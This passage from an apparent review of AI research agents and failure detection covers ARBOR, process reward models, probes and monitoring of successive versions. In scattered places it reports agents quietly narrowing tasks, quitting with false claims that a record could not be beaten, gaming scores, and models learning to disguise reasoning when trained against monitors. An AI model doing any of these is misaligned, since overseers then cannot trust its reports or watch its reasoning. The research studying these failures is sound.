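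Epoch also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 began to build SDPO but abandoned it after several negative experiments, when it should have persisted because the method was known to work. A rule that made agents quit sooner would have made this failure more likely, so agents need to judge more accurately how much a negative result proves.

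### Success with an automatic score

Agents have beaten people on some research problems where a program scores each attempt. Anthropic gave nine agents the problem of training a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered,

PGR = (result − weak model's score) / (best possible score − weak model's score),

where the best possible score comes from training the strong model on correct answers. For example, if the weak model scores 60% and the best possible score is 80%, a result of 70% gives a PGR of 0.5. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

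The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because they worked 800 hours in total and the researchers only tuned existing methods. Later work makes it less likely that such gains come only from exploiting the score. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that agents had found training methods that reduced deception and other faults, and that the best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. That method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and in a separate test of behaviour over longer conversations.

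An automatic score doesn't guarantee success, though. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one GPU to turn a base model into a useful assistant. The best agent's models averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the developers' official versions, which were made with far larger teams and budgets. On the narrower skill of calling software tools, an agent beat the official version 89% to 67%.

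Agents also give up on scored tasks. *the era of (auto) research* (Bakouch, 2026) describes attempts to train a small language model in record time. Claude Code stopped every nine or ten hours, claiming that the record could not be beaten, and resumed when told to go on. A program can easily give that instruction, which makes sense as long as each new attempt gets a score. The Codex agent received similar encouragement along with its reviews, but still produced a weak paper.

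### Faster progress at Anthropic

The strongest evidence that AI already speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal benchmark scores, computing and staffing data, and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

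That interval doesn't cover all the uncertainty. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also can't fully check the conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

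Faster progress is compatible with agents that judge research directions badly, because people at Anthropic still control the research and use AI mainly as an assistant. Employees using the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. Suppose that were true of a share f of the work and the rest went no faster. The overall speed-up would be

S = 1 / (1 − f + f/12).

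With f = 0.5, S is only about 1.8. The employees' figure comes from informal polls, and not all research divides so neatly. Still, the formula shows how decisions that AI doesn't speed up can limit how much the whole process speeds up.

OpenAI's agents have also progressed unevenly. The company's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October 2026 they completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% at launching them. METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role, so the division of labour may not last.

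### Verifier, model or scaffold

The scaffold (the software around the model) is probably not the main cause of the failures in the shadow evaluations. The agents failed in much the same way in Codex as in OpenClaw, the open-source scaffold used for the main runs. After early trials, Kirgis and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.8 to explore for longer and had Fable 5 improve the scaffold, but neither change solved the problem. They did not try a scaffold that decides for the agent whether to continue, for instance by starting several projects separately and stopping the weakest.

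The model matters. When Prime Intellect ran different models in one scaffold on a similar training-speed task, Fable and Opus 5 led at every budget. But better models have not removed the problem. Inc. Russia describes a Carnegie Mellon test of nine systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 15 open scientific problems. Astra did best, but the systems often documented problems instead of fixing them, and in 21 of 135 papers they quietly narrowed the task. The exact counts are uncertain because Astra also judged the papers, and scientists agreed with its quality assessments only about two-thirds of the time.

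The verifier seems to explain more of the difference. A score lets an agent compare a new direction with the old one after a short experiment, while a rejection doesn't show which alternative would be better. Epoch's agents had scores and still failed, perhaps because their training runs were expensive and noisy and the existing method was already strong. A score probably helps most when attempts are cheap and the existing method leaves plenty of room for improvement. None of these experiments tested the same agent on the same question with and without an automatic score, so they can't separate the verifier's effect from differences between the tasks.

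## How the failures can be detected

A detector compares what a system does with a reference, such as an earlier step, an earlier version of the system or a result from the outside world. The choice of reference determines how soon a warning comes and which failures the detector will miss.

| What the detector sees | Signal | Earliest warning | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reasoning trace | A step that conflicts with earlier ones | During the answer | Misses a false premise that all later steps fit |
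| The model's internal states | A probe's estimate that the answer will be wrong | Before the model writes its answer | May fail on new kinds of task |
| The training curve | Reward, or accuracy on test problems | Between updates | Often shows damage only after it has happened |
| The sequence of versions | Abilities gained and lost | After each version | Misses abilities that nobody tests |
| The world outside | Results the system did not produce | After an outside test | Slow, costly and sometimes also misleading |

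### The reasoning trace

Most programs that check a trace look at one step at a time. They search for repeated phrases, for words such as "alternatively" that signal a change of approach, or for steps to which the model gave a low probability. But whether a step is a mistake often depends on what the model established much earlier. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, therefore track the state of the whole argument in three stages:

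1. A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, classifies each step as one of seven operations, such as deriving a result, making an assumption or rejecting a hypothesis. It also puts the content into a standard form, so that two wordings of the same fact count as one.
2. An ordinary program adds the step to a tree. Each point in the tree holds a result and everything the model established on the way to it, and each assumption opens a new branch.
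3. Fixed rules compare the step with the tree as it stood before, and report any of 11 types of failure.

In one logic puzzle, Qwen3-8B split the problem into two cases at step 66. At step 86 it dropped the second case, which could still have led to the solution. Step 90 contradicted the assumption behind the first case. The model rejected that case at step 112 and justifiably moved on at step 113. A search for words that signal a change of approach flagged both step 86 and step 113, although only step 86 was a mistake.

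Li and colleagues applied the method to Qwen3-8B's traces on logic puzzles, planning problems and the 24 Game, in which the player combines numbers to make 24. The table compares traces of the same length on the same task to show how each failure was associated with a wrong answer.

| Type of failure | What the model does | Odds ratio for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Repetition** | | |
| Re-derivation | Derives a result it already had | 0.98 |
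| Derivation after rejection | Builds on a hypothesis it has rejected | 0.66 |
| Redundant check | Rechecks a result when nothing relevant has changed | 0.37 |
| Subgoal churn | Returns to a subgoal without making progress on it | 1.28 |
| **Underthinking** | | |
| Branch abandonment | Drops a hypothesis that could still work | 1.07 |
| Subgoal abandonment | Drops an achievable subgoal for good | 1.24 |
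| Post-answer attempt | Keeps searching or checking after finding a correct solution | 0.08 |
| **Unsupported deduction** | | |
| Premature finalization | Gives an answer that contradicts the task or its own results | 10.12 |
| Infeasible derivation | Draws a conclusion its results don't allow | 2.90 |
| False rejection | Rejects a workable hypothesis for a false reason | 0.87 |
| False verdict | Records the wrong outcome for a check | 1.70 |

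The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. If comparable traces end in a wrong answer 20% of the time, the odds are 0.25. An odds ratio of 2.90 raises them to 0.725, which is equivalent to a 42% chance.

The highest ratio is high partly by definition, since an answer that contradicts the task is wrong. Infeasible derivations are more informative because they can occur long before the answer, as wrong commitments do. The model's own checks caught fewer than a third of them on every task. The ratio for post-answer attempts is very low because this failure requires the model to have found a correct solution, which it usually goes on to give. Even so, between a sixth and a third of the failed traces, depending on the task, contained a correct solution at some point.

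Most kinds of repetition were not associated with wrong answers. Maniparambil and colleagues found something similar when they classified errors in 750 reasoning traces from grid puzzles. Repeated reasoning was among the most common patterns, but inserting it into traces had no measurable effect on accuracy. Moves that broke a forgotten rule appeared in only 2–7% of traces, yet inserting them was among the interventions that reduced accuracy most. A detector that only counts suspicious steps will therefore predict wrong answers poorly.

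Four expert reviewers confirmed 78% of the steps that ARBOR had flagged as unsupported deductions. Of all the unsupported deductions they confirmed, ARBOR had found 80%, and two other methods had found 9% and 11%. ARBOR therefore missed at least a fifth, and probably more, because the total excludes errors that no method flagged. The three shares add up to 100%, so the methods hardly overlapped, and ARBOR had missed almost all the errors that the other two found. If ARBOR really caught 80% of all such errors, it should have caught most of those too, unless the way the researchers chose steps for review limited the overlap.

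ARBOR is also unsuitable for detecting failures as they happen on unsolved problems, because it uses the known solution, or a program that can search for one, to check whether a branch could still succeed. It works only where a program can represent every state of the problem, and Li and colleagues have validated it only on Qwen3 models. They suggest training a lighter detector on ARBOR's labels, but haven't tested whether this reduces failures.

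### Process reward models

A process reward model is a language model that scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Chen, Wang and Qu trace the approach to Lightman and colleagues, who found that rewarding correct steps worked better than rewarding correct answers. Lightman's team needed people to label individual steps, which is expensive. Developers can also produce labels automatically by sampling continuations from each step and counting how many reach the right answer.

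The score for step t estimates

s<sub>t</sub> = P(step t is correct | problem, steps before t).

A program can then multiply the scores to rank whole solutions. However, each score takes the earlier steps, shown to the right of the bar, as given, so a step can score well by following correctly from a false premise. In the earlier travel-time problem, the model misread 90 miles as 90 kilometres, then did two correct calculations. Suppose the false statement scores 0.90 because it looks like a harmless restatement, and the two calculations score 0.99 each. The total is 0.88. A correct solution must convert miles into kilometres. If that less familiar step scores 0.85 and the other two score 0.99 each, the total is 0.83. The process reward model would then rank the wrong solution higher, because only the score for the false statement could reflect the error, and the correct arithmetic after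 it still scored highly.

In ARBOR's logic puzzle, the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B failed to flag step 90, which contradicted an assumption made 24 steps earlier, but flagged the reasoning model's correct retraction at step 112. Overall, it found only 9% of the confirmed unsupported deductions. This was a hard test because the reward model was made for mathematics and the tasks included planning and logic puzzles. A newer or more suitable reward model might do better.

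Using such a score as a training reward makes it less useful as a detector. Chen, Wang and Qu cite work by Gao and colleagues on learned reward models, in which true quality first rose and then fell as optimisation of the score continued. A model's written reasoning may also not show what drives its answer. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by OpenAI researchers, warns that training a model against a monitor can lead it to disguise its reasoning.

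### The model's internal states

A correctness probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's internal values to estimate whether the answer in progress will be right. It is the same kind of classifier as the detector of outdated knowledge described earlier, but developers train it on right and wrong attempts. It adds very little computation and can run at any step, even before the model has written an answer.

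We have some reason to expect useful information there. In the experiment with pictures, the image still favoured the right option after the written reasoning had turned towards a wrong one. Anqi Zhang and colleagues used probes for self-verification in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), and Kortukov and colleagues (2026) predicted a reasoning model's later behaviour in order to steer it. Li and colleagues cite both and propose training a probe on ARBOR's labels to warn of a particular kind of failure, not just a wrong answer.

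A probe can look accurate without detecting mistakes. Suppose half the problems in a test are easy and the model gets 90% of them right, while the other half are hard and it gets 30% right. A probe that only detects whether a problem is hard will have an AUC of 0.81, because most wrong answers come from hard problems. On a new set where every problem is equally hard, its AUC will fall to 0.5, the same as guessing. A better evaluation compares the probe's scores on right and wrong attempts at the same problem, then repeats the comparison on a kind of task the probe wasn't trained on.

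Li and colleagues' search for early warning signs suggests that transfer between tasks will be difficult. They trained classifiers to distinguish the state of ARBOR's tree just before a failure from its state at similar moments when no failure followed. In the 24 Game, the classifiers reached an AUC of 0.91 for branch abandonment and 0.78 for infeasible derivations. On logic puzzles and planning problems, the signal was weaker overall and was strong for only one type of failure on each. These classifiers use the tree rather than the model's internal values, but a probe trained to imitate them would probably show the same differences between tasks.

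A probe that does transfer can still cause harm if a program acts on every warning. Suppose it catches 70% of wrong answers and also flags 20% of right ones. If the model is right 80% of the time, 47% of the warnings are correct. If the model is right 95% of the time, only 16% are, so restarting at every warning would mostly discard good work. This may partly explain why the trap detector lowered accuracy in GPT-OSS-120B, the strongest model the researchers tried it on. As models improve, a detector has to produce fewer false alarms to remain equally useful.

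### The training curve

The training program already records the reward, so monitoring it takes almost no extra work. But the majority-vote experiment showed that neither the reward nor entropy is a reliable warning. Accuracy on separate problems with known answers is a better signal, although in the programming experiments that ended in collapse, it usually fell too suddenly to give an early warning.

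A late warning is still useful if the developer has saved earlier weights. Lin simulated a rule on completed runs of the 7B model: stop after three consecutive falls of more than two percentage points, then go back to the peak. The peaks chosen this way averaged 34.2% accuracy, compared with 11.8% at the end of the ordinary chains. The simulation is optimistic because it treats the highest of several noisy scores as the model's true accuracy. It also doesn't show how later runs would have gone if they had started from those weights. The early-stopping rule that Lin actually ran reached 22.2%.

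Choosing which weights to restore can be difficult. Lin restarted training from three points in one long run. The runs from steps 50 and 100 ended at 81% and 77% accuracy, but the run from step 150 ended at zero, although it started with higher accuracy than the run from step 100. Lin restarted only once from each point, so chance may explain the difference. If it doesn't, the damaged weights couldn't be identified from a single accuracy score, which is a reason to measure several abilities.

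### A monitoring routine for successive versions

Comparing versions of a system detects problems later than reading a trace does, but it can reveal gradual losses that no single answer would show. The same method works for trained weights and for an agent's memory, skills or code.

1. Before training starts, list the abilities to improve and the abilities to protect. Write a test for each, with one hidden set of problems for choosing between versions and another for the final result.
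2. Test the starting version, and retest it unchanged alongside later ones to measure ordinary variation.
3. At regular intervals, save a complete copy of the system and test that copy with many attempts per problem. Calculate the success rate for one attempt and for several larger numbers of attempts.
4. Stop if the target ability has not improved for three checks in a row, or if a protected ability has fallen by more than an agreed margin and a repeat test confirms it. Return to the last version that passed.
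5. Run the final test once, on the version chosen.

*EvoPolicyGym* (2026) tests agents that repeatedly revise their own strategies. In each environment, it uses 16 cases to choose a version and 32 others for the final evaluation, and the agent sees neither set. The separate evaluation cases are necessary because the version that scores best on the first 16 probably does so partly by luck. *EvoPolicyGym* also records every drop in score and how complex the agent's strategy becomes.

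The evaluation must also stay the same, because a developer who upgrades the evaluator along with the agent can't tell which of them changed the score. *GDPevo* (2026) recommends holding constant the model, prompt and rules of any agent that organises the tests, and keeping a full record of every attempt.

#### Why one success rate is not enough

If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c are right, a good estimate of pass@k is

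pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) counts combinations as before. With 2 right answers among 64 attempts, this gives 3% for one attempt and 24% for eight. One set of attempts can therefore provide both figures.

The choice of k, the number of attempts counted per task, can change which agent scores higher. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) tested evolved agents on DeepSWE, a benchmark of software tasks they had not evolved on. In a simple scaffold called MiniSWE, the original agent averaged 23.5% over eight attempts and solved 57.5% of the tasks at least once. All four evolved agents had lower averages, from 21.1% to 23.2%, but three of them solved more tasks at least once, up to 61.9%. In OpenAI's Codex, all four solved more tasks at least once than the original, but two had lower averages.

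A developer would conclude from the average alone that evolution had failed in MiniSWE, but would usually conclude from eight attempts alone that it had worked. Both differences are small. The percentages are consistent with a set of 113 tasks, which would make the largest gain in MiniSWE only five tasks.

#### A target that rises while a protected ability falls

Suppose a developer trains a model to write Python and wants to protect its ability to write C++. The protected test has 400 problems, and the developer saves a copy of the model every 100 updates.

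| Updates | Python, one attempt | C++, one attempt | C++, at least once in 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| 100 | 48% | 50% | 79% |
| 200 | 54% | 49% | 74% |
| 300 | 57% | 44% | 66% |
| 400 | 58% | 38% | 60% |

If the developer tests only Python, the last version looks best. The first-attempt C++ score shows little sign of a decline at 200 updates. If the model by then fails 14 problems it solved at the start and solves 10 it failed, a loss at least this lopsided would occur by chance 27% of the time. By 300 updates, it fails 40 problems it solved at the start and solves 16 it failed, and a loss at least that lopsided would occur by chance only about 0.1% of the time.

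Coverage reveals the decline sooner. At 200 updates, the model no longer solves 36 C++ problems that it used to solve at least once, and it has started solving 12 others. An imbalance this large would also occur by chance less than 0.1% of the time. If the agreed margin is three points, the routine stops here and returns to the copy from 100 updates. This gives up six points in Python, so the developer has to judge how much C++ matters and may reasonably decide that the trade isn't worth it.

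Repeated testing also produces false alarms. Testing ten protected abilities at 20 checkpoints takes 200 tests, so a 1% significance threshold will produce about two false alarms even if nothing has changed. Repeating each failed test with new attempts removes most of these false alarms.

Lin's results contain a similar conflict between abilities. After three training runs, ordinary REINFORCE models scored 45.6% on Python and 17.8% on C++, while models trained with an early system for reviewing each run scored 32.1% on Python and 24.3% on C++. The better method therefore depends on the test, although each method had only three chains and the uncertainty ranges for the C++ scores overlap. SkillOpt showed a similar conflict on the trading tasks of Lin and colleagues.

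Lin acknowledges that the routine will not detect a loss in an ability that is not on the list. Adding tests reduces this risk, but only for abilities that somebody thinks to test.

### Whether a system can see that its objective is wrong

Chen, Wang and Qu argue that a system can't detect frame lock-in from inside, because doing so "requires a vantage point outside the loop's own criteria". Whether that is true depends on what the loop includes. The agent that spent days cleaning temperature data still had its original instruction to improve a rainfall forecast, so it could have checked whether reducing temperature errors improved the forecast and found that it didn't. A system can therefore detect a bad intermediate goal if it can measure progress towards a higher one, but it can't check its highest goal this way.

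The best example of such a check comes from the system mentioned earlier that stopped relying on its own development score. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system trained a Nemotron model for a competition on reasoning puzzles. In each of four rounds, eight agents worked on separate copies of the same training code, and one of them ran an unchanged recipe to measure noise. Another agent then compared the results and wrote instructions for the next round. The table shows the internal development score, the score on the competition's public leaderboard, and the change in the leaderboard score divided by the change in the development score.

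| Round | Development score | Leaderboard score | Leaderboard change per unit of development change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 0.79 | 0.80 | – |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 | −0.25 |

In the first two rounds, raising the development score was a good strategy. In the third, the agents found ways to raise the model's score on equation puzzles, its most obvious weakness, from about 0.65 to as high as 0.82, but the leaderboard score barely changed. When an agent instead reduced the weight of those puzzles in training, the model did worse on them internally but no worse on the leaderboard. The system concluded that equation puzzles were not limiting the leaderboard score. For the fourth round, it requested changes that might lower the development score but improve the leaderboard result, such as rebalancing the types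 of puzzle. The final score of 0.86 placed eighth among about 4,000 entries, just behind the best human entry at 0.87.

Shi and colleagues argue that the system had changed "what counted as evidence" and not merely searched harder. This is true of the development score, and it counts against any claim that automated systems always keep pursuing a misleading measure. But it only partly answers the claim about frame lock-in. People had written fixed rules that the agent couldn't edit. These rules made the leaderboard authoritative and required the agent to use the gap between the two scores as a signal, so the system never had to judge whether the leaderboard was a worthwhile target.

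The evidence is also thin. Shi and colleagues ran the campaign once, and the improvement after the change of strategy was 0.01. Luck could explain a gain that small, since each round had several candidates. The earlier separation between the two scores is more convincing because several experiments gave similar results.

A stronger test would give the system both scores and a description of the model's purpose, without saying which score is authoritative. The researchers could change that purpose partway through so that neither score measured it anymore. Noticing this would require more than comparing the two scores, though the system would still need a description of the new purpose.

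### Judging research before it begins

Research agents also need to judge a proposed experiment before any results exist. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SoundnessBench* with 1,099 proposals extracted from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They removed the results and asked 12 models whether each experiment could properly test its hypothesis. They checked the models' answers against the conference reviewers' scores, by which 641 proposals counted as sound and 458 as unsound.

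With an ordinary prompt, the models approved 74.0% of the unsound proposals on average and 91.8% of the sound ones. With a strict prompt to reject any proposal that was not clearly strong, they approved only 19.9% of the unsound proposals, but also only 36.2% of the sound ones.

The strict prompt made the models more cautious but no better, on average, at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. The average gap between their approval rates for sound and unsound proposals was 17.8 points with the ordinary prompt and 16.3 with the strict one. GPT-5.4 had a gap of 39 points with the ordinary prompt but rejected every proposal with the strict one, while Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 25 points to 39 with the strict prompt. Because the same instruction can help one model and make another useless, developers have to test the exact combination of model and prompt they plan to use.

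For an agent that produces many weak ideas, approval from such a judge would mean very little. If 20% of its ideas are sound, the average approval rates under the ordinary prompt give

P(sound | approved) = 0.2 × 0.918 / (0.2 × 0.918 + 0.8 × 0.740) = 24%.

The agent would spend most of its computing time on unsound experiments. Under the strict prompt, the figure rises to 31%, but the agent would discard nearly two-thirds of its good ideas.

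The conference reviewers had read the full papers, so they may have marked some proposals down for problems that only the results revealed. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the same text the models saw. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers judged unsound. Only one researcher judged each proposal, so another might have disagreed, and the study didn't test the strongest models released later in 2026.

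Even a perfect score on this benchmark would leave frame lock-in undetected, because Ho and colleagues deliberately measured whether an experiment could test its hypothesis, not whether the hypothesis was worth testing.
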